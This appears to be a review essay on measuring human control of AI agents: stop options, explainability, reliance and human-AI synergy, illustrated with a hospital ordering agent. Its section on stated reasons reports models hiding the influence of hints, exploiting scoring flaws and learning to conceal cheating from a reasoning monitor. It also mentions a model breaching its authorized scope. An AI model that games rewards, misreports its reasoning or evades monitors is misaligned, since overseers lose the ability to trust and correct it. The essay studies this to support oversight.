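### What developers disclose

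Hospitals choosing an agent today would find little of this information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a pause or stop option described for 20 of them. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

Users of five of the 30 agents could not easily intervene in or redirect a task once it had started. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from service. The ward's "pause" button has the same weakness.

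Noticing a problem may be just as hard. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions, but 12 either didn't monitor usage or only told users when they reached a usage limit.

Staufer and colleagues counted what developers had documented by the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved. An agent may therefore have a stop option that isn't documented, or a documented one that doesn't work. The researchers asked the companies to correct mistakes but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

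Naik and colleagues write that existing evaluations rarely distinguish how well an agent performs its task from whether someone can interrupt it. They compiled 103 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and searched the titles and abstracts by keyword. Only 8 appeared to cover authorization and 11 consequential actions. A keyword search can miss relevant tests, but the low numbers suggest that control has received much less attention than performance.

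Developers may test more than they publish. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a developer can make staying within scope a condition for release, separate from the model's capability. An outsider would need to know the limits, the number of runs and the rate of breaches OpenAI considered acceptable to judge whether another model had passed the same standard.

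An AI system may also fail to comply with an instruction it has received, so testers have to confirm that its actions really stop.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The disagreement would be easier to resolve if researchers tested the same agents in both ways. They could first rank several supply agents by functional results, such as the time they take to halt and the share of their actions that can still be reversed after various delays. Clerks at different hospitals would then supervise each agent during normal work, under different workloads and with a few planted mistakes. The researchers would compare the share of wrong orders that the clerks stopped in time.

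If the functional ranking predicted the clerks' results at every hospital, buyers could use the cheaper functional tests to choose an agent. They would still need tests with people to learn how many mistakes would get through. If the agents ranked differently depending on the clerks or their shifts, a functional score would not be enough even to choose between them.

The driving studies make the second result more likely, at least where agents differ in how they alert people. In the experiments with and without a sound, a test of the steering and brakes would have rated both versions the same. A functional test might do better if it also measured how soon an alert reached the clerk, and researchers could find out by adding that measure to the ranking. The clerks would have to work with the agents for several months before researchers planted the first mistake, because a one-morning trial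 would miss the loss of attention that comes with a reliable system.

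## Do explanations help people control an autonomous system?

An alert can prompt the clerk to check an order before it goes out, but she still has to decide whether forty boxes of gloves are a mistake. Kuwajima and Ishikawa group explainability with controllability under collaboratability, which suggests that one supports the other. That seems reasonable, because a clerk who can see why the agent placed an order should be better at spotting the orders it should not have placed.

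Experiments have often found that people who receive an explanation tend to accept more of a system's advice, including bad advice, although some kinds of explanation help them catch mistakes. The case that explainability supports control therefore depends on how an evaluator defines explainability and how she tests it.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

A system that its programmer understands may be unclear to a nurse. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) therefore define explainability relative to a particular group of people, a particular context and a particular aspect of the system. A system is explainable in this sense if something can produce an explanation that makes any representative of the group understand that aspect in that context. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) concludes that no system is explainable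 "per se".

For *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and debated competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. They arrived at a similar definition, in which a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information that enables A to understand X in C. The explainer could be the system itself, a separate program or a colleague.

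With the variables filled in, it becomes clear how little the sentence "the agent is explainable" says on its own.

| Addressee | Aspect | Context | Information that might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Why this order is for forty boxes | Ten minutes before dispatch | The scanner's reading, recent deliveries and normal use |
| Technician | Why the forecast rises every Friday | A day in the workshop | The forecast's inputs and their weights |
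| Auditor | Who approved the limit on order size | An inquiry months later | A dated log of settings |

The technician's information would be useless to the clerk, who has ten minutes. An agent can pass in one row and fail in the others, so a single explainability score would not show a hospital which rows the agent passed.

Transparency, which ISO/IEC 25059 includes, is a weaker requirement, because the clerk can receive appropriate information without understanding it. Interpretability is harder to define. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a synonym for explainability, while *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) distinguishes the two and adds comprehensibility and understandability. A practical distinction is that a person can follow an interpretable model directly, such as the rule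 "order forty boxes when the count falls below twenty". The clerk still won't know why the agent ordered gloves if nobody shows her the rule or the count.

Leue and colleagues also distinguish explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event they explain. On the ward, an explanation helps the clerk control the order only if it arrives while she can still cancel the order, though a later one might prepare her for the next night.

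### Reasons that caused an action and reasons that merely fit it

Natale expected a separate ISO/IEC standard to define explainability. In September 2025, ISO/IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, which defines it as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification is a guide to methods, so it does not place explainability in the SQuaRE tree.

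In its March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of reasons for a system's decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. If the agent ordered gloves because a scanner reported an empty shelf, that report is the rationale. "The ward has many infectious patients" could be a justification, even if the agent never checked the patient numbers.

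Under the draft, either a rationale or a justification counts as an explanation if it is put into terms that people can understand. This definition is too broad for control. The clerk would check the shelf and find the fault if she were given the rationale, but she would approve the order if she were given the justification, which sounds better. A quality model that uses explainability to support control should require the rationale.

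Leue and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to consist of provably correct information that measurably contributes to a person's understanding. They argue that engineers can meet this standard because systems are built from models, but this is doubtful for an agent whose behaviour comes from machine learning. They also concede that a model of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct, which is the problem on the ward. "The scanner reported zero" would correctly explain the agent's decision without showing whether the shelf was empty.

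*Exploring the means to measure explainability* describes a quality model for explainability that draws on metrics, heuristics and questionnaires. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues applied a quality framework to an existing navigation system and reported that the resulting explanations increased use, acceptance and satisfaction. These results don't show that the explanations helped drivers control the system, because a driver might use it, accept it and be satisfied with it while following a bad route.

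Researchers agree little on what to measure when evaluating explainable AI. In a preliminary review of 160 publications, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers 105 studies of systems that adjust their own behaviour, and only 56 of them define explainability, whether explicitly or implicitly.

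### Testing the explanation, the understanding and the use

An evaluator can examine the explanation itself, what a person understands from it, or what the person then does. Each of these tests is slower and more expensive than the one before, but more informative about control.

Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. The questions in the table apply them to the order for gloves.

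| Property | Question about the explanation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it give the factors that really produced the order? |
| Completeness | How much of the agent's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Does the same order always get the same explanation? |
| Continuity | Do nearly identical orders get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the order was for forty boxes and not twenty? |
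| Covariate complexity | Can a person make sense of the factors it mentions? |
| Compactness | How long is it? |
| Composition | Are its format and layout clear? |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate information about certainty? |
| Context | Does it suit the clerk's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what she already knows? |
| Controllability | Can she adjust it or ask for more detail? |

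"Controllability" here refers to control over the explanation. An agent could do well on it without having a stop button.

A program can check several of these properties without any users. To test correctness, it could change the scanner's reading and check whether the order changes. If the order stays the same, the reading did not produce it, and an explanation that cites the reading is wrong. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. They also avoid people's bias toward simple explanations that match their expectations, which Nauta and colleagues found other researchers warning about.

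That bias matters a great deal for control because a correct explanation of a system's mistake should often look odd. The explanation "Forty boxes, because the shelf is empty" looks odd to a clerk who unpacked forty boxes yesterday, which is her clue that the system is wrong. A developer who revises explanations until they always match users' beliefs could remove that clue.

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining AI between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing, and only one in five included an evaluation with users.

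To test understanding, the evaluator asks people to predict what the system will do, either next or after a change to its input. She compares people who have seen explanations with similar people who have not:

understanding gain = share of actions predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without

Suppose clerks on the ward judge 20 situations, and the agent would order gloves in ten of them. Without explanations, a typical clerk predicts 12 correctly. With explanations, she predicts 18, so the gain is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A good situation to include in this test is one where the scanner reads zero the morning after a delivery of forty boxes. The agent would order more, but a clerk who assumes that it is sensible will predict that it won't.

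For a test of use, the clerk has to act on the orders. She can do well in two ways, by stopping wrong orders and by leaving correct ones alone, and an evaluator needs both rates:

error detection = wrong orders cancelled in time ÷ wrong orders

correct acceptance = correct orders left alone ÷ correct orders

discrimination = error detection + correct acceptance − 1

Discrimination is 0 for a clerk who cancels everything or nothing, and 1 for a clerk who makes no mistakes. In *How to measure the quality of explanations of AI predictions*, the Slovak research institute KInIT recommends a similar comparison, of how well people detect a model's wrong predictions with and without explanations.

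### When trust rises and error detection falls

Suppose the hospital divides its clerks into two similar groups and gives every clerk the same 200 orders during a day shift, 20 of which are wrong. The figures are invented and are for a typical clerk in each group.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Agent's actions predicted correctly | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 |
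| Error detection | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
| Correct acceptance | 162 ÷ 180 = 0.90 | 171 ÷ 180 = 0.95 |
| All decisions that were right | 174 ÷ 200 = 0.87 | 179 ÷ 200 = 0.895 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The clerk with explanations trusts the agent more, predicts it better and makes more correct decisions overall, but she also lets 12 wrong orders through instead of eight. A clerk may learn that the agent orders whenever a scanner reads zero, then accept that reading as a good enough reason and stop looking at the shelf.

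The overall share of right decisions does not show this because most orders are correct. Whether the explanations do more harm than good depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the trial they add four missed errors and prevent nine needless cancellations, so they do net harm if a missed error is more than 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times as bad as a needless cancellation. But one order in ten is wrong in the trial, compared with one in a hundred in the invented month. If the explanations changed decisions at the same rates in that month, they would add only 0.8 missed errors and prevent 19.8 needless cancellations per 400 orders. The threshold would then be nearly 25. The explanations would probably be worth having for orders of gloves, but they could be dangerous for orders of a drug.

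Questionnaires would not reveal the problem. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) includes a widely known satisfaction scale, on which people rate whether an explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and useful to their goals. On one item, they rate whether the explanation lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to. The clerk could strongly agree with that item and be wrong, because nobody has told her about the 12 orders she missed.

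*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022), a comparison of fifteen surveys, therefore recommends appropriate trust as an outcome measure. Trust is appropriate if people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is close to what discrimination measures.

### What the earlier experiments found

Chazette and colleagues' catalogue, compiled from the literature, lists explainability as having a positive effect on user control. They reason that explanations may give users "a greater sense of control", but users who feel more in control do not necessarily stop more mistakes. They also record that explanations can lead people to agree with wrong suggestions and can distract them in critical situations.

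*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a pattern close to the invented one on the ward. Across its experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models were functionally identical, but the researchers varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its inner workings.

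People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. A clerk with a screen full of weights and forecasts could overlook one absurd reading. In the quality model, a good score for understanding therefore cannot replace a test of error detection.

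Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the tests used to evaluate explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. People judged the fat content of meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some did a proxy task, predicting the AI's answer, and others made the actual decision. Neither the proxy task results nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted how well they decided.

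In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered questions from law school admission tests, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This was a demanding test of explanations because participants who didn't get them still saw how confident the AI was, which seems to have been enough for them to benefit from its advice.

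These experiments predate the wide use of language models, and their participants answered isolated questions for a few minutes. The ward's clerk knows her stock and will use the same agent for months. Her knowledge could help her spot a bad reason for an order, but after many good orders she could stop reading the reasons.

### Explanations from language models and agents

The question has become more pressing because a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

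The effect of inconsistencies shows that people read explanations and can notice when the parts don't fit. But developers work to make models more coherent, and a consistent explanation won't warn readers that an answer is wrong. Sources are a more reliable aid because readers can check them against something outside the model.

Long explanations can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short "this count is uncertain" might therefore help the clerk more than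 a paragraph about seasonal demand.

For agents, the explanation is often a plan that the user can read before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used a language-model agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent worked well when its plan was good and the user took part where necessary, but flawed plans that seemed plausible easily misled people. Reading the plan in advance gives users time to intervene, but they may still miss its mistakes.

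A 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found no clear benefit from explanations for joint performance.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its output?

All this assumes that the explanation is true. Many language models generate reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. If it were, it would provide the rationale in the ISO/IEC draft without extra work.

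Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its answer by introducing a known influence on that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern.

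Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Anthropic applied the same idea to newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the model's answer, it had evidently influenced the output, and the reasoning should have mentioned it. The measure is:

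faithfulness = cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a scoring flaw let them earn points with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

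Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test is still useful, and the hospital could adapt it by adding a supplier's discount to the agent's input in 100 trial orders. If the discount raises the quantity in 40 orders and the agent's stated reason mentions it in ten of those, faithfulness is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. In the other 30, the clerk would read about expected demand and not learn that the discount had tripled the order.

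A model's stated reasons can be worth reading even when they are unfaithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could see the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers heavily penalized suspicious reasoning during training, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention there.

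Stated reasons are therefore more useful for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. If the agent's reasoning mentions a discount, the clerk has something to investigate, but reasoning that mentions only patient numbers is little evidence that a discount played no part. Training an agent to give reassuring reasons could make this worse.

### The reply that people need an active role

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that many experiments only let people approve or reject a machine's suggestions, which gives them little reason to think about those suggestions. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, argue that explanations do not change this passive role, and that designers should give people a more active one.

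One proposal is to divide autonomous AI into "primitives", small agents whose purpose and operation people can easily understand. The person sets priorities and decides which primitives to use. To find suitable primitives, a designer breaks a job down into goals, tasks and subtasks, then works upwards from the smallest, looking for units with a clear purpose, traceable steps and a manageable size. In an example from railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it combines many trade-offs. Identifying the trains that a disruption will affect at a given place and time is a better one.

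On the ward, "manage the glove supply" would be a poor primitive, but "list the shelves where the count disagrees with recent deliveries" would be a good one and would have exposed the broken scanner. Dettling and colleagues had not yet built or tested such a system, so the design is promising but not yet shown to help people catch more mistakes.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own decision before showing them the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. A hospital that chose its agent by user satisfaction would probably reject the designs that best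 prevent overreliance.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce overreliance, depending on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much people stood to gain from a right answer. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

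This fits Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's advice. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources helped.

The clerk handles about 13 orders a day. If she has to work out the reason for each one from stock records, at ten minutes an order, checking takes over two hours and she will soon give up. If the agent reports "shelf B reads zero, forty boxes delivered yesterday", she can check the shelf in a minute, or all 13 orders in 13 minutes. She might also skip the orders where the two figures agree. The message is useful because it gives her two facts she can compare with each other and with the shelf.

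Other reasons can't be checked in time. "Demand will rise by 30 per cent next week" may accurately report the agent's forecast, but the clerk can't verify the forecast before the order leaves. She could ask for the evidence behind it, such as the number of booked operations, and check that instead.

The reply is therefore right about verification and plausible about the active role. But the people in these experiments were given a question they had to answer, whereas the clerk first has to notice that there is an order to check.

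### What would justify a separate sub-characteristic

People want explanations. In the student survey on human-AI collaboration in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the item about which criteria led to a result had a median importance of 5 out of 5, the highest of the 12 items. This is a good reason to offer explanations, but it is weak support for counting them as a form of control.

Deters, Droste and Schneider, in *A Means to what End?*, call explainability a means to an end, so how to evaluate it depends on the goal. If the goal is control, an evaluator could measure error detection directly and leave explanation to the designer. Groen, Deters and colleagues, in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, say the need for explanations depends more on the people than on the system. A sceptical user may need to see in detail how a system reached its answer, while a carefree one needs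 to know its limits. A fixed product score is therefore hard to define, but still possible, because interaction capability already refers to specified users.

Explainability would deserve its own sub-characteristic as a support for control if an experiment showed that it does something that alerts, controls and plain facts do not. The hospital could compare three groups of clerks:

- One group sees only the order.
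- Another also sees the scanner's reading, recent deliveries and normal use.
- The last sees the same facts and an explanation of how the agent used them.

The explanation would have to help clerks catch more of the system's errors than the facts alone do, without making them accept fewer of its correct outputs. If clerks with only the facts did just as well, the benefit would come from appropriate information, which transparency already covers.

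Such an experiment needs far more people than the rule of twenty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in error detection from 0.60 to 0.75, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the hospital would need about 150 clerks in each group if every clerk faced one wrong order. The calculation is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 149

To support a quality model, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several agents and show that a score for the explanation, such as its correctness or the understanding gain, predicts how many errors people catch. Otherwise evaluators would have no valid measure for the sub-characteristic. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues are evidence against using the understanding gain as that measure, at least for the systems they tested.

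The evidence so far does not meet this standard. It better supports a narrower requirement, that the system should show the user facts she has time to check before an action takes effect. A committee could add this requirement to transparency or operability and test it with planted errors. Explainability might still deserve a separate entry for other purposes, such as helping an auditor find out who approved a limit or a technician repair the forecast. An evaluator should then report the score for those purposes, not as evidence that the clerk can stop a wrong order.

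## Does collaboration effectiveness belong to the product or to the team?

A clerk who can stop the agent and understands its orders may still add nothing to the result. This happened in the hypothetical month on the ward, when 396 of 400 orders were right and would have been right without her. Collaboration effectiveness, which Kuwajima and Ishikawa place under product quality, should capture whether the clerk improves the result.

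An evaluator cannot calculate collaboration effectiveness from the software alone. They also need a person to work with the system, a task for the two to do, and a baseline for comparison. If the result depends heavily on these choices, the property may belong to the team, and SQuaRE should list it under quality in use.

### One result and two baselines

Suppose the hospital takes 100 difficult cases from its records, such as an empty-shelf report during an outbreak, and experienced nurses agree on the right order for each. The clerk alone gets 80 right and the agent alone gets 85. When the clerk reviews the agent's proposals and makes the final decision, together they get 83 right.

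Augmentation compares the joint result with the person alone. Synergy compares it with the better of the two:

augmentation = 83 − 80 = +3

synergy = 83 − 85 = −2

The agent helps the clerk, but the hospital would have got two more orders right by using the agent alone. The company that sells the agent could advertise the clerk's improvement, and a manager who wants to save on wages could cite the agent's better result without her.

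Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually mean synergy, because otherwise they could use whichever of the two is better alone. Augmentation is still a useful comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Both figures can also change for reasons that have little to do with how well the two work together. Each row of the table below varies one thing about the original pair, and all the figures are invented.

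| Pair | Clerk alone | Agent alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 85 | 83 | +3 | −2 |
| Better agent | 80 | 90 | 86 | +6 | −4 |
| Weaker agent | 80 | 75 | 82 | +2 | +2 |
| More experienced clerk | 88 | 85 | 90 | +2 | +2 |
| Clerk out of practice | 70 | 85 | 83 | +13 | −2 |

The better agent gives the ward three more correct orders but makes synergy worse. The weaker agent makes synergy positive even though more of the ward's orders are wrong, so a developer aiming only for synergy could achieve it by making the agent less capable. In the last row, the clerk has left the ordering to the agent for a year and forgotten part of her job, so augmentation has more than quadrupled although nothing has improved. An evaluator should therefore report all three scores, with the joint result first, and never a difference by itself.

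Some tasks have no sensible baseline. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) objects that the usual comparison assumes someone can attempt the task alone. If a robot can't attach a hose without its operator, and the operator can't reach the hose, both baselines are zero and synergy equals the joint score.

### What happens when the two disagree

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) explains where augmentation and synergy come from. It classifies each case by whether the person's first judgement, the system's advice and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns.

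Suppose the clerk writes down her own answer before she sees the agent's. Both are right in 70 of the 100 cases, and both are wrong in five. She changes nothing in these 75 cases, so the joint result depends on the 25 cases where only one of them is right.

| Before the final decision | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right, agent wrong | 3 | 7 |
| Clerk wrong, agent right | 10 | 5 |

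The clerk corrects three of the agent's mistakes but rejects five of its right answers, so the synergy is 3 − 5 = −2. The agent corrects ten of her mistakes but leads her to abandon seven right answers, so the augmentation is 10 − 7 = +3. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy is positive exactly when both differences are positive, provided the final decision always follows the answer of the human and the agent when they agree.

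If the clerk had settled all 25 disagreements correctly, the pair would have scored 95, a synergy of ten points. The pair lost that gain because she chose the wrong side too often.

Campagner and colleagues applied this method to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three. With X-rays of the spine, the orthopaedists were right 79 per cent of the time, the AI 78 per cent and the two together 88 per cent. With knee scans, the radiologists were right 76 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent and the two together only 77 per cent.

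In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their data, clinicians in all four studies kept their own judgement in most disagreements with the AI, so the difficulty seems to have been recognizing good advice. In one study, radiologists kept their first judgement in 440 of 507 disagreements, rejecting the AI's advice 238 times when it was right and 202 times when it was wrong. The data do not come from a controlled comparison, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

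Agreement between a person and an AI can also mislead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. On the ward, the clerk might read "zero" on her screen, see the agent's order and count these as two signs that the shelf is empty, although both come from one scanner. If she looked at the shelf, she would add new information, and the joint result would be better with the same software.

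### Measuring how the two work together

A joint score does not show a designer what to fix, so researchers also measure the process. One approach is to count how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a pair of them that start from the person's own first answer:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected on the agent's advice ÷ cases where only the agent was right = 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67

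relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against the agent's advice ÷ cases where only the clerk was right = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30

The clerk uses good advice fairly well but gives in to bad advice. The rates of accepting good advice and resisting bad advice can move in opposite directions, as error detection and correct acceptance can. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who received explanations with examples accepted good advice more often than people whose explanations listed features, but they resisted bad advice less often than people who received no explanation.

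A combined score can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without (40.0 per cent), so the gain is not evidence that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

Good reliance does not guarantee synergy either. A hypothetical novice clerk gets 64 cases right alone, and an agent gets 90. Only the agent is right in 30 cases, and she follows it in 20 of them. Only she is right in four cases, and she holds firm in three. Her rates of 0.67 and 0.75 seem respectable, but the pair gets 83 cases right, seven fewer than the agent alone. Because she can correct the agent in only four cases, even a modest tendency to reject good advice loses more correct answers than she can recover.

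Reliance measures suit systems that give advice. For physical work, the roboticist Guy Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) sets out measures of fluency, which is how smoothly two partners' actions fit together. In the example below, a robot and a porter work together for ten minutes, with the robot bringing boxes and the porter putting them on shelves.

| Measure | How to work it out | Restocking the ward |
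|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | Time the person is inactive ÷ total time | 240 s ÷ 600 s = 0.40 |
| Robot idle time | Time the robot is inactive ÷ total time | 180 s ÷ 600 s = 0.30 |
| Concurrent activity | Time both are active ÷ total time | 240 s ÷ 600 s = 0.40 |
| Functional delay | Waits between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's ÷ total time | 60 s ÷ 600 s = 0.10 |

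A designer could use these figures to find out whether the robot makes the porter wait. They don't measure the quality of the work, so a robot that promptly delivers the wrong boxes could score well. Most of them are also less useful for the supply agent. The hospital bought it so that the clerk could do other things, so a day when she and the agent rarely work on the same order may be a good one. Delay is still worth measuring, because the ward's main problem is the hours that pass between a doubtful order and the clerk's first look at it.

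### What the meta-analyses found

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks had different scales, they converted every result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

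On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two parties alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If clerks' scores on 100 orders had a standard deviation of ten orders, a clerk working with the AI would get about two fewer orders right than the better party alone.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) |
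|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with an open-ended response | +0.19 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Results differ much more by whether the human or the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it.

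One of the experiments they discuss shows why it is difficult to give a product a single score. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so synergy was −4 points. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so synergy was +9 points. Compared with the AI alone, people and the AI together did worse on the reviews and much better on the birds.

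Results vary widely around the averages. Choosing the better party after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because a lucky run can make either party look stronger than it is.

These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI, but the pattern has persisted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Average augmentation was g = 0.53 and average synergy was g = −0.35. Synergy was still negative without the outliers, at −0.20.

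The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, while the augmentation figure comes from 451. Most researchers had therefore not measured what the AI could do alone, so they could not tell whether the person was holding it back. The automated method adds some uncertainty, since the researchers who used it checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

In the update, there was more synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 there were too few such experiments to tell. This is a correlation, but it would make sense on the ward, where the clerk knows about outbreaks and the agent is better at arithmetic.

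Time to learn may matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the earlier data and finds tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies where people were told whether their decisions had been right. A clerk who hears about every surplus delivery could improve over several months without any change to the agent.

### Skill with AI as a separate ability

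If the person's skill affects the joint result, an evaluator needs a way to separate it from the contribution of the software. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

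Riedl and Weidmann modelled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose a clerk has an ability of 0 alone and 1.5 with the agent. On a case of difficulty 1, her chance of a right answer is 27 per cent alone and 62 per cent with the agent. Because the model accounts for difficulty, a clerk who gets easy cases does not look like a better partner for the agent.

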